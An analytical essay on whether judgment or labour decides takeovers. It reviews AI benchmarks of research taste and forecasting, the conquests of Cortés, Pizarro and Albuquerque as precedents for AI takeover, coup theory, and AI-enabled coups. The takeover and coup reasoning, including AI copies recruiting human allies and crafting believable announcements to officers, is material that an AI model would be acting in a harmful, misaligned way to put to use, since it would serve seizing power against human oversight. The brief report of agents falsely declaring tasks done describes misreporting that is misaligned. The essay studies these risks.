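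More time doesn't always help a single agent either. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested small models on 361 desktop tasks. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 made little difference to most models' success. They ran out of steps less often but more often declared success before finishing. Splitting the work between one model that wrote plans and another that carried them out reduced accuracy. Choosing among several plans recovered some of that loss but used many more tokens. These models are far weaker than the best ones of 2026, but an agent that can't tell when it has failed still doesn't benefit much from more time.

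### How well AI judges research plans

Choosing between research proposals resembles choosing between strategies, because both involve predicting what will work before anyone has tried it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured in *TASTE* how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

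The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other work, did about as well as a coin flip. Almost all the models scored close enough to chance that they could have been guessing.

However, the test has only 92 pairs, and someone who guessed on all of them would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The scores also measure agreement with researchers,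 who may be wrong about which project would succeed, so a model with better taste would lose points when it correctly disagreed with them.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) has models choose between options that arise partway through long research and engineering tasks. A model gets credit only if it makes the right choice with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Under this scoring rule, that is better than it looks next to the 60% on *TASTE*.

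*IdeaTaste* (2026) shows that even a large number of attempts can miss the approaches researchers take. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, based on papers available in 2025, and the proposals were compared with what researchers published in 2026. They covered much the same problems and general methods as the published papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing who had written it rated the AI proposals that resembled no human paper lowest, which suggests that these were not good ideas people had overlooked. If an AI almost never produces the right kind of plan, fifty attempts are unlikely to include one, and better judgment in choosing among them can't make up for that.

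### Designing the study or choosing the question

AI models do much better at deciding how to carry out research than at deciding what to research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research ideas in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Copies of an AI attempting a takeover might likewise be excellent at organizing an attack on a particular target but poor at deciding whether to attack at all.

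AI does best when it can measure its own success. For this reason, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems with measurable results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, and they contrast these with safety problems where people would have to judge the work. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in other models. The agents could try a method, see how it changed the scores on public tests, and try again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

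Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton skeptics about AI forecasting, write with Rishi Bommasani of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). Work at Epoch AI is consistent with this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

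But a wide gap between AI's performance on two kinds of task doesn't permanently limit its performance on either. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people on *TASTE*. AI may also be learning some kinds of judgment quickly. According to analyses that Hall and Myers cite, AI's skill at directing its own research has doubled about every three months since late 2025 and has already passed that of human experts.

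### Forecasting

Forecasts are easier to check than strategies because the event eventually either happens or doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts of AI models and people on ForecastBench. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

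In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. Its trend line projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved much since that report, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed. The superforecasters' score was for the median of the group's forecasts, so it already benefited from combining opinions. The superforecasters' errors are probably less alike than those of copies of one model, so an AI might have to be better than each of them individually to match the group.

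An AI that forecasts as well as superforecasters would help a group predict who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war. It would help less with predicting how a government would respond to a kind of attack that nobody has ever tried, because AI can practice on thousands of past elections and wars but would have no past examples of such an attack.

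## Conquests by small expeditions

No AI has ever tried to take over the world, so past examples have to come from human history. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind AI 2027, chose three from the early sixteenth century in his blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro brought down the Inca Empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each usually had at most about a thousand European soldiers.

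In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he wrote the post because people seemed to have too simple a model of military takeover. On that model, a group can take over the world only if it has, or can grow to have, more power than everyone else combined. The conquistadors never had close to that much power. If they are a good guide, an AI might not need Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, or more than half of the world's output.

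### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés reached the Mexican mainland in spring 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, including over 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had authorized Cortés only to survey the coast. Cortés founded a town, Veracruz, and had its council elect him commander, which put him directly under the Spanish king. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* calls this a crucial step. He also destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat.

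He then marched into Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. Its warriors fought the Spaniards for about 20 days. Cortés held his position, and eventually the Tlaxcalans made a truce and joined him. Staying was among the most important decisions of the campaign, but he had little choice. As HistoryNet points out, if he had withdrawn, he would probably have faced execution for disobeying Velázquez and would have lost the allies he had made on the coast.

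In November the Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. The following May, Cortés had to leave to confront Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Velázquez had sent with twice as many men to arrest him. Cortés surprised and defeated Narváez and took the survivors into his own army. But Pedro de Alvarado, whom he had left in charge of the capital with at most 200 men, massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés got back into the city but had to fight his way out at night, losing half his men, according to World History Encyclopedia.

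Tlaxcala sheltered the survivors. When Cortés began the siege of Tenochtitlan in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. They surrendered on August 13, after what Luis, in *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, describes as a brutal 75-day siege.

These two attempts on the same city are close to a controlled comparison. The same commander led both, and with Narváez's men he probably had at least as many Spaniards in June 1520 as he did a year later. The biggest change was in the number of allies, although by the second attempt he also had boats and smallpox had reached the city. Without allies, 500 Spaniards facing 80,000 warriors would each have had to be 25,600 times as effective as an opponent to win under Lanchester's square law, and 160 times as effective even if all the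 fighting were one-on-one.

Most of the work was easy to divide. Tens of thousands of people fought, carried supplies, dug and provided food, and Tlaxcalan porters carried the boats over the mountains in pieces. All of this depended on a few decisions, and the most important may have been Tlaxcala's decision to take in the beaten Spaniards in July 1520. If it had turned them away, the expedition would probably have ended there. More labor did make up for bad judgment, since the allied armies won back what Alvarado's massacre had lost. Better judgment probably could not have replaced those armies.

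### Whether the allies were using the Spaniards

Many historians now reject the question of how a few hundred Spaniards beat an empire. Dyck (2024) calls it misleading in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent histories. One of those historians, the archaeologist David Carballo, stresses in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Tlaxcalans supplied knowledge of the land and of local warfare as well as tens of thousands of warriors. He told Discover Magazine that Cortés "was being coached all the time by Native peoples themselves".

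The historian Matthew Restall goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). According to a review by Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre of nobles in Cholula, a city that had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala to join the Aztecs. In his account, Moctezuma was never a prisoner and let the Spaniards in as curiosities for his collection of animals and people. Restall sees the final siege as a war between factions of the Nahuas, the people who spoke the Aztecs' language. He considers Cortés a mediocre captain who achieved little before 1519 and failed in Honduras and California afterwards.

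If Restall is right about Moctezuma, one of the cleverest decisions in Kokotajlo's account didn't happen. The story of the hostage emperor comes largely from Cortés's letters to the king, in which he was trying to excuse his disobedience. But Indigenous accounts have a similar problem. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* explains that Tlaxcala sent the Spanish Crown a painted history of its help along with a request to be exempt from tribute. The importance of the allied armies is better supported, because Cortés admitted it even though he had reason to claim the credit himself. *The Native Conquistador* (Brian, Benton and García Loaeza, 2015) quotes his letter telling the king how valuable the help of Texcoco's ruler had been.

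Texcoco was a founding member of the Aztec alliance. Its previous ruler had fled to Tenochtitlan as the Spaniards approached, but several of his brothers and half brothers sided with Cortés, who made one of them ruler. So the allies were using the Spaniards, whether to defeat an old enemy or to win a family quarrel. Moctezuma may have been trying to use them too. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall portrays him as a canny strategist who hoped the Spaniards would strengthen his rule.

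For a while the allies got much of what they wanted. Their old enemy was gone, and Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. But they misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires taxed the cities they conquered but didn't try to control their politics or religion, whereas Spain was starting to build an empire that ruled directly. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

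The Spaniards' judgment therefore worked mainly by directing other people's labor, and those people were making strategic judgments of their own. Five hundred men without allies would have failed however well Cortés chose, and Tlaxcala's warriors hadn't managed to overthrow the Aztecs before he came, so the conquest supports neither view in its simple form. Part of what the Spaniards contributed may have been a plan that many separate groups could fit their own actions to, which is what Van den Steen's strategist contributes.

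An AI that could recruit people in this way would need fewer copies of itself. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, in which the first group wins and the advisers become its real rulers. But such an AI would depend on the judgment of its human allies, who might refuse to help or turn on it before it could do without them.

### Pizarro in Peru

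Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca Empire was larger than the Aztec Empire and had tens of thousands of troops, but it had just been through an epidemic, probably of smallpox, and a civil war. The winner of that war, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca because Pizarro promised he came in peace. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and took him captive. They gave orders through him for months, extorted an enormous ransom in gold and then killed him.

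Next the Spaniards allied with some of the Inca generals, occupied the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppets. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards fought a civil war among themselves and didn't fully control the region until 1572.

Cajamarca is the best evidence in the three cases for the value of a single judgment, because Pizarro had no large Indigenous army there and his success depended on the ambush. He would probably have lost an open battle against the Inca army. More soldiers might have hurt his chances, since Atahualpa might not have let several thousand of them come so close. The ambush was valuable because the Inca state was already organized to obey one man. Its officials and soldiers carried out their captive ruler's orders and held back from attacking, so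 the capture was somewhat like a coup, in which people seize a state from within.

Keeping Peru took much more labor than capturing its emperor. The Spaniards captured him in a day, but securing the empire took forty years and a great deal of local help. Dyck notes that thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied the conquistador Sebastián de Belalcázar in the north, and that Andean soldiers fought for various Spanish factions.

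### Albuquerque's ports

Albuquerque wanted to control trade and had no plan to conquer whole empires. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of a few ports from which the Portuguese could shut others out of the Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. His opponents were far richer, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

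Albuquerque took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, in 1511. He failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, and didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates his success in writing that he completed the plan by 1513.

The important judgment here was which ports to take. Thousands of merchant ships had to pass through a few narrow places, so a small force in a fort at one of them could affect far more trade than the same force elsewhere. Albuquerque didn't make all of these choices alone. Timoja, a local privateer, persuaded him to attack Goa.

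The work was harder to divide than in Mexico, because a thousand men couldn't attack four distant ports at once. More labor sometimes helped. Albuquerque lost Goa within months to the sultan of Bijapur's army, then retook it with reinforcements. At Aden, however, his scaling ladders broke under the weight of the soldiers climbing them, so more men at the foot of the wall would not have helped much.

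### Skill, weapons and disease

Kokotajlo attributes the three conquests to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, though he thinks neither advantage was huge. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known Mexico much better than Cortés did.

He also doubts that one small region produced three brilliant commanders at once by chance, and thinks the commanders had more experience of conquest than their opponents. The Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for over a century. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

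Kokotajlo tested some of this by making predictions before he read William Prescott's 1840s histories of the two Spanish conquests. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. But he had also given a 65% chance that the Aztecs had some disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and after reading Prescott he marked that prediction "unclear". So his evidence for a gap in experience is stronger for Peru than for Mexico.

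Prescott is also an awkward source for this test. According to Dyck, Prescott's tradition presents brave and resourceful European men as the main actors and Indigenous people as secondary, and much recent scholarship is an attempt to get away from it. One commenter on the predictions made a similar complaint about using such an old book. In his later talk, Kokotajlo said he had learned much more from reading history books but hadn't changed his overall opinion.

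Readers of the original post objected that disease might explain the conquests better than skill. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and several other European diseases. In Peru, an epidemic struck before Pizarro arrived and probably helped cause the civil war. In Mexico, smallpox seems to have come with Narváez's expedition, when Cortés had already been in Tenochtitlan for months. The disease killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the city's defenders, but it also killed many Tlaxcalans.

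Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott that without the disease Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. If his chance was only about 10%, disease could still have been the main reason he won. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease took away 90% of an empire's strength, the conquistadors still beat an enemy a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand times. That assumes strength falls in proportion to population. An epidemic that kills rulers and generals can reduce a state's ability to act by more than the share of people it kills, and in both empires it killed an emperor.

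His other reply is that disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's success, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean already had much the same diseases as Europeans. This is a good answer to the claim that disease explains all three conquests, but Sharman (2021) offers another explanation for Portuguese success. In *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period and gained control of Asian seas largely by default, because the local powers cared mainly about land. StrategyPage's review of the book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, adds that the Europeans secured mostly small footholds on the coasts of Africa and Asia.

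If Sharman is right, Albuquerque won partly by taking ports that the region's strongest rulers weren't trying very hard to keep. Malacca was a city-state, so its ruler lost everything, but the great land empires lost very little. Albuquerque's conquests are the one case that disease can't explain, so that case is also the least like a takeover. Holding those ports gave Portugal a strong position in sea trade but nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage.

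### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo chose these cases because the conquerors won. He rejects the charge of cherry-picking because three such conquests from one small region and period seem too many for coincidence. He adds that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for every success, because the Aztecs and Incas had the two biggest empires in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean. Before he had heard of Albuquerque, he also predicted that he would find a third example. But a search for successful conquerors will miss the ones who failed.

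Many expeditions failed. A Macmillan history textbook describes several failures in what is now the southern United States. Calusa warriors killed Juan Ponce de León in Florida in 1521, and sickness and hostile neighbors soon ended the settlement that Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded in Georgia in 1526. Narváez landed about 400 men in Florida in 1528, and eight years later only four were left, according to Christians Read's *Panfilo de Narvaez* (2019). Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, set out in 1539 to find another empire as rich as Peru. He had more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro, but found no such empire. He and about half of his men died on the journey.

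Other men with experience of conquest failed too. In 1534, Alvarado took about 500 Spaniards and thousands of Guatemalans toward the Inca city of Quito. Many of them died in the snow of the Andes, and Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, got there first and paid Alvarado to leave. Cortés spent nearly two years on a campaign in Honduras that killed many of his soldiers, and when he came back, other people were governing Mexico.

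These failures suggest that experience wasn't enough and that the target mattered a great deal. Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, points out that the centralized farming empires fell quickly, while nomadic and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. The Araucanians in southern Chile held out until the 1880s. The Chichimecs of northern Mexico fought the Spaniards for 40 years, until the Spaniards gave up on conquest and made peace through conciliation. Conquering Yucatán took 40 years.

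Technology could explain part of this pattern, because horses were useless in the jungle and nomads who got horses could fight the Spaniards to a standstill. But these peoples also had no emperor whose capture would paralyze everyone else, and no resentful imperial subjects for the Spaniards to recruit. On either explanation, the commander deserves less credit, although choosing a suitable target also takes judgment. De Soto looked for another Peru, but he couldn't have known that there wasn't one.

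The clearest evidence that a commander's judgment matters is Cortés's victory over Narváez in 1520. Both men led Spaniards with similar weapons in the same place, and Cortés won with half as many soldiers. However, this was a single surprise attack, and Cortés then took over Narváez's army. The victory is therefore weaker evidence about conquering an empire than about winning a battle.

One real example is enough to establish Kokotajlo's most modest claim, that a small force can occasionally conquer a huge region quickly, so the failed expeditions don't refute it. But they make it hard to say how often this happens or whether skill was the reason, since with enough expeditions, a few would probably have succeeded by luck even if all the commanders were equally good.

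A fair sample would include expeditions regardless of how they ended. A researcher could list every expedition of fewer than 2,000 soldiers that set out to seize territory between 1490 and 1600, including those of non-European powers. For each, the researcher would record the number of soldiers and allies, the weapons on both sides, the commander's experience, and whether the target had one ruler, a civil war or an epidemic, then check whether experienced commanders won more often when their forces and targets were similar. Even this list would probably include too many successes, because an expedition that vanished is less likely to have left records than one that succeeded.

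## Coups and the October Revolution

Political scientists have compiled lists of this kind for coups, including failed ones. This section starts with the October Revolution because people who lived through those years argued over whether judgment or well-organized labor had won it. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, overthrew the Provisional Government, which had ruled Russia since the fall of the tsar earlier that year.

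### Lenin's letters from hiding

Lenin had been in hiding since July, when the government cracked down on his party, the Bolsheviks. In September they won majorities in the soviets (workers' and soldiers' councils) of Moscow and Petrograd, then the capital. Lenin began writing to the party's Central Committee that it had to seize power at once. Leon Trotsky, who directed the rising in Petrograd, writes in *The History of the Russian Revolution* that the committee rejected the proposal and voted to burn copies of one of the letters.

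Lenin then went around the committee. He wrote directly to party organizations in both cities, made sure that district workers saw his complaints, and announced his resignation so that he could campaign against the leadership, though he never left. On October 10 he came to a committee meeting in a wig and won the vote 10 to 2. The members hoped to start by October 15 but missed that date. A larger meeting on October 16 confirmed the decision by 20 votes to 2. Even then, six voted to delay action until the party had consulted its delegates to a coming national congress of soviets, and three abstained. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd on October 25.

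Trotsky argues that if the Bolsheviks hadn't taken power in October or November, they probably never would have. Workers and soldiers had just deserted two other socialist parties that talked without acting, and he thinks they would have deserted the Bolsheviks too within two or three months. The government would have used that time to make peace with Germany and break up the revolutionary organizations. Trotsky had earlier cited Germany in 1923 as a case where revolutionaries missed an exceptional opportunity.

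Trotsky wrote after losing a power struggle with Stalin, and he accuses Stalin of siding with the doubters in 1917. He therefore had a motive to stress how close the other leaders came to failing. But the votes suggest that without Lenin the committee would have waited longer. Whether waiting would have ruined the party's chances is much harder to know.

Lenin's practical plans were less impressive than his strategic judgment. In September he wanted to surround the theater where a political conference was meeting and arrest the government. Two weeks later he wanted to attack Petrograd with troops from Finland. The party carried out neither plan, although sailors from the Baltic Fleet joined the final rising. Nikolai Bukharin, a committee member, recalled that in September they had expected to win in the two big cities but not to hold the rest of the country. According to the revolutionary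 writer Victor Serge, government troops suppressed the Tashkent soviet when it took power that month.

So the committee may have helped Lenin by refusing to obey him for a few weeks. If its members had all been copies of Lenin, they might have attacked in September.

### Squads at the power station

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte credited the Bolsheviks' success to technique. In *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, a chapter of a 1931 book, he calls Lenin the revolution's strategist and Trotsky the tactician of the coup. In his account, a small force of disciplined men can take a modern state by seizing the parts that make it work, such as railway stations, power plants and telephone exchanges, all at once and before anyone reacts, and leaving ministries and parliaments for later. He thought Trotsky had paid no attention to Russia's special situation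 and that the same tactics would work in almost any country.

Malaparte's counterexample in *Wolfgang Kapp* is a failed coup in Berlin. On the night of March 12, 1920, troops under General von Lüttwitz entered the city, replaced the police at the main crossroads and ministries, and made an official named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. They met almost no resistance. The legal government fled and called a general strike. Within a day Berlin had no trains, electricity or newspapers, and many government clerks refused to work for Kapp. He gave up on March 17. Malaparte faults him for occupying the ministries but neglecting the power plants and railway stations.

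However, soldiers in a power plant can't produce electricity if the engineers have gone home. Kapp brought in engineers and skilled workers of his own, but too late to repair the services, and when the troops tried to force people back to work, they only caused bloodshed. The strike is better evidence that a coup needs a great many workers to cooperate than that it needs better squads.

Neither Malaparte's account nor Trotsky's easily explains all the events elsewhere in Russia. Trotsky reports that the Bolsheviks' military organization in Moscow agreed unanimously that the party had to take power but couldn't settle how. The rising there nearly failed, which supports Malaparte, since agreement on the goal wasn't enough. But in Kazan the rising succeeded before the one in Petrograd had begun. A participant quoted by Serge said that the garrison of forty thousand soldiers wouldn't have let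 the local soviet refuse power, and that troops from Moscow could never have got past them.

The historian Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), puts more weight on this mass support and on the government's errors. The government tried to send much of the Petrograd garrison to the front, which turned the soldiers against it. On October 24 it moved to close Bolshevik newspapers, which let the Bolsheviks present their attack as a defense of the soviets. Trotsky's own evidence fits this quite well. At the October 16 meeting, the Bolshevik Nikolai Krylenko said there was no need to worry about who would start the fight, because the dispute over the garrison had already started it. The Bolsheviks were also lucky that their opponents postponed the soviet congress from October 20 to October 25, which gave the Bolsheviks five more days to prepare.

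The work of occupying Petrograd was easy to divide, since one squad could take the telephone exchange while another took a railway station. But small squads could succeed only because few soldiers would fight for the government. Doubling the number of men in the capital that week would probably have helped little, whereas acting a month earlier or later might have mattered a great deal. Lenin's judgment was therefore valuable mainly because many people were already willing to act on it or stand aside. Cortés's judgment had been valuable for a similar reason once he had allies.

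### Battles, elections and coordination games

Standing aside is common in coups. For the book *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed many of the officers involved in coups in Ghana. Singh counts an event as a coup attempt only if some part of the army, police or security forces takes explicit action to overthrow the government, and counts the attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

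Singh compares three theories of what decides a coup. The first treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skillful side wins. The second treats it as an election, in which officers back the side they agree with and the more popular side wins. Singh prefers the third, which treats it as a coordination game, in which each person wants to act as the others will. Plotters therefore win by getting others to believe that they will win, according to Good Authority, a political science site. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, adds that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they took; they worried about themselves and their soldiers.

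A small calculation shows why an officer's politics might matter so little. Suppose an officer prefers the government. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to the officer if the government wins and 8 if the coup wins. Being on the losing side is worth −100, because it may mean prison or death. If the officer thinks the coup has a chance q of winning, the two choices are worth

joining: 8q − 100(1 − q)

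staying loyal: 10(1 − q) − 100q

Joining is better when 218q > 110, or when q is above 50.5%. For an officer who prefers the coup, the 8 and the 10 swap places, and the threshold is 49.5%. The two officers disagree about who should rule but will nearly always make the same choice. If losing were worth 0 instead of −100, their thresholds would be 56% and 44%, so officers' politics affect their choices more when the punishment is mild.

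Since q depends mostly on what other officers do, each officer tries to guess what the others will guess. Tom Davidson of Forethought explains in AXRP episode 46 (2025) how a minority can exploit this. Suppose a tenth of the army seizes the main buildings, frightens the senior commanders into silence and announces that the army has changed sides. The rest may all prefer the old government, but they can't safely meet to find out. If they hear no one object, they may conclude that the coup has won. In an open fight under Lanchester's square law, each soldier in that tenth would have to be 81 times as effective as an opponent to match the rest.

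This is why plotters used to target the radio station first. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters who claim to be in control usually aren't yet, and hope that claiming it will make it true. A broadcast also lets every listener know that the others heard the same thing at the same moment. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh argues that social media doesn't do this. Ten thousand private messages could carry the same words to the same officers, but no officer would know who else had received one.

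A meeting can serve the same purpose. Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters gather the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed. If nobody speaks up, each commander sees that the others are silent too.

### Why generals do better than colonels

Singh found that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leaders. If coups were mainly battles, colonels and majors should do well, because they run the fighting units. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar gap when they divided 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, as army chiefs and defense ministers do. These insiders succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for other officers, who were mostly from the middle and lower ranks.

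Singh attributes the gap to generals' ability to make success look certain. They can call meetings, they know the other commanders, and people believe them when they say the army is united. The comparison fits the coordination theory but doesn't prove it. Generals can also give orders to colonels, and they may know better than a captain whether a plot is likely to work, so the gap could partly reflect the chain of command or better choices about when to try.

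The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows the difference between strength and expectations more clearly. The plotters had the support of the top officers and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance from the Russian parliament. Orbach describes how Yeltsin's side spread the impression, partly through false reports, that the plotters were weak and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to attack the parliament, and called off the attack. Another division wouldn't have solved this problem, because the plotters would have doubted its obedience too.

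### What a success rate of one half means

In Singh's data, 238 of the 471 attempts succeeded, or just over half. Albrecht and colleagues compare their dataset with five others, and the success rates range from 40% to 51%. The rates differ partly because the datasets use different definitions. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list many researchers use, count attempts by any elite within the state apparatus, whereas Albrecht and colleagues count only military plotters and require them to hold power for ten days.

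The success rate of one half, which seems high for something so dangerous, covers only the plots that people launched. Coup attempts are rare. *Coups and Regimes* counts 491 since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). It argues that no one would risk prison, exile or death without some assurance of success.

Suppose 1,000 groups of officers want to seize power. Fifty of them have an 80% chance of succeeding, and the other 950 have a 5% chance. If they all tried, about 9% would succeed. If only the 50 strong groups tried, along with 40 weak ones that misjudged their chances, about 47% would succeed. A researcher who saw only those 90 attempts might think that groups who want to seize power could do so about half the time, although most of them had little chance.

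For the same reason, the success rate wouldn't necessarily rise if AI made coups easier. More groups might try, including some with poor odds, and the rate could stay near one half while the number of successful coups doubled. The 29% success rate among lower-ranking officers suggests that many plotters either accept bad odds or can't recognize them. That fits the worry that the first to attempt a takeover may be the one that most overestimates its chances.

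### When nobody believes the announcement

Orbach thinks the coordination theory is broadly right but that Singh goes too far in setting aside ideology and civilians. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Senior generals were divided, and some who hadn't chosen a side seemed ready to join. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the uprising and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself, and after that no one with influence could support the rebels. In July 1944, the German officers plotting against Hitler kept assuring their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but few believed it once they learned that Hitler was alive.

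In both cases, officers could still have been trying to join the likely winner. Ideology mattered because it determined what they could believe about one another. No broadcast would have persuaded a Japanese general that the rest of the army was about to disobey the emperor. A plotter therefore has to judge which claims people will believe, and sometimes they won't believe any that would help the plot.

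In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz objects that good messaging may be a result of a coup's strength instead of its cause. Plotters might reach the radio station only because the guards already despise the government, and sound convincing only because the government is failing. Rabinowitz also notes that a 1967 attempt in Ghana, which Singh presents as a near success for messaging, collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, so it is hard to say how well the theory applies elsewhere.

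Controlling the news has also become harder. During Turkey's attempted coup in 2016, the plotters broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through a phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, the best-known statement of the battle theory, Edward Luttwak concedes that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a dozen and social media has taken much of their audience. He still describes a coup as politics that needs "guns as an aid to persuasion", which is close to Singh's view.

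### One announcement, many squads

Separate groups can do much of the work of a coup, such as occupying the airport, arresting ministers, blocking roads and repeating the announcement on every channel. Doing these things at the same time works better than doing them one after another, because each success makes other officers more likely to think the coup has won. Plotters with too few people to do this will struggle however well they plan.

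The plotters' decisions about when to move, whom to approach beforehand and what to claim can't be divided in the same way. They can't try several dates and keep the best, and any extra officer they approach may report the plot. The claim has to be the same everywhere and believable to people who know the army well. According to Rabinowitz, Singh blames a garbled message for the failure of Hugo Chávez's widely supported 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela. A thousand AI copies could each draft an announcement and test it on simulated officers, but if they broadcast several different ones, listeners would reasonably conclude that no one was in charge.

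These decisions also affect one another. A general's support makes a bold claim believable, but winning that support takes time, which raises the risk of discovery. More troops can make up for a poor choice in one of the three decisions only if there are enough to win a real fight, which neither side wants in most coups.

### When the soldiers are machines

Even a successful coup needs people to keep working for it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could remove this need, because AI systems loyal to a small group could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires. Kapp's engineers went on strike, but a government with its own AI engineers could keep the lights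 on. (It would also need robots for the physical work.)

The report focuses especially on executive coups, in which a head of state removes the legal limits on their own power, usually over several years. Davidson thinks AI would help in two ways, which match the two views of takeover fairly closely. A leader could replace reluctant humans with obedient machines, which is an advantage in labor. A leader who controlled the best AI and denied it to opponents could also outmaneuver courts, legislatures and rival parties, which is an advantage in judgment. As with Amodei's virtual Bismarck, the second advantage shrinks if opponents have similar AI.

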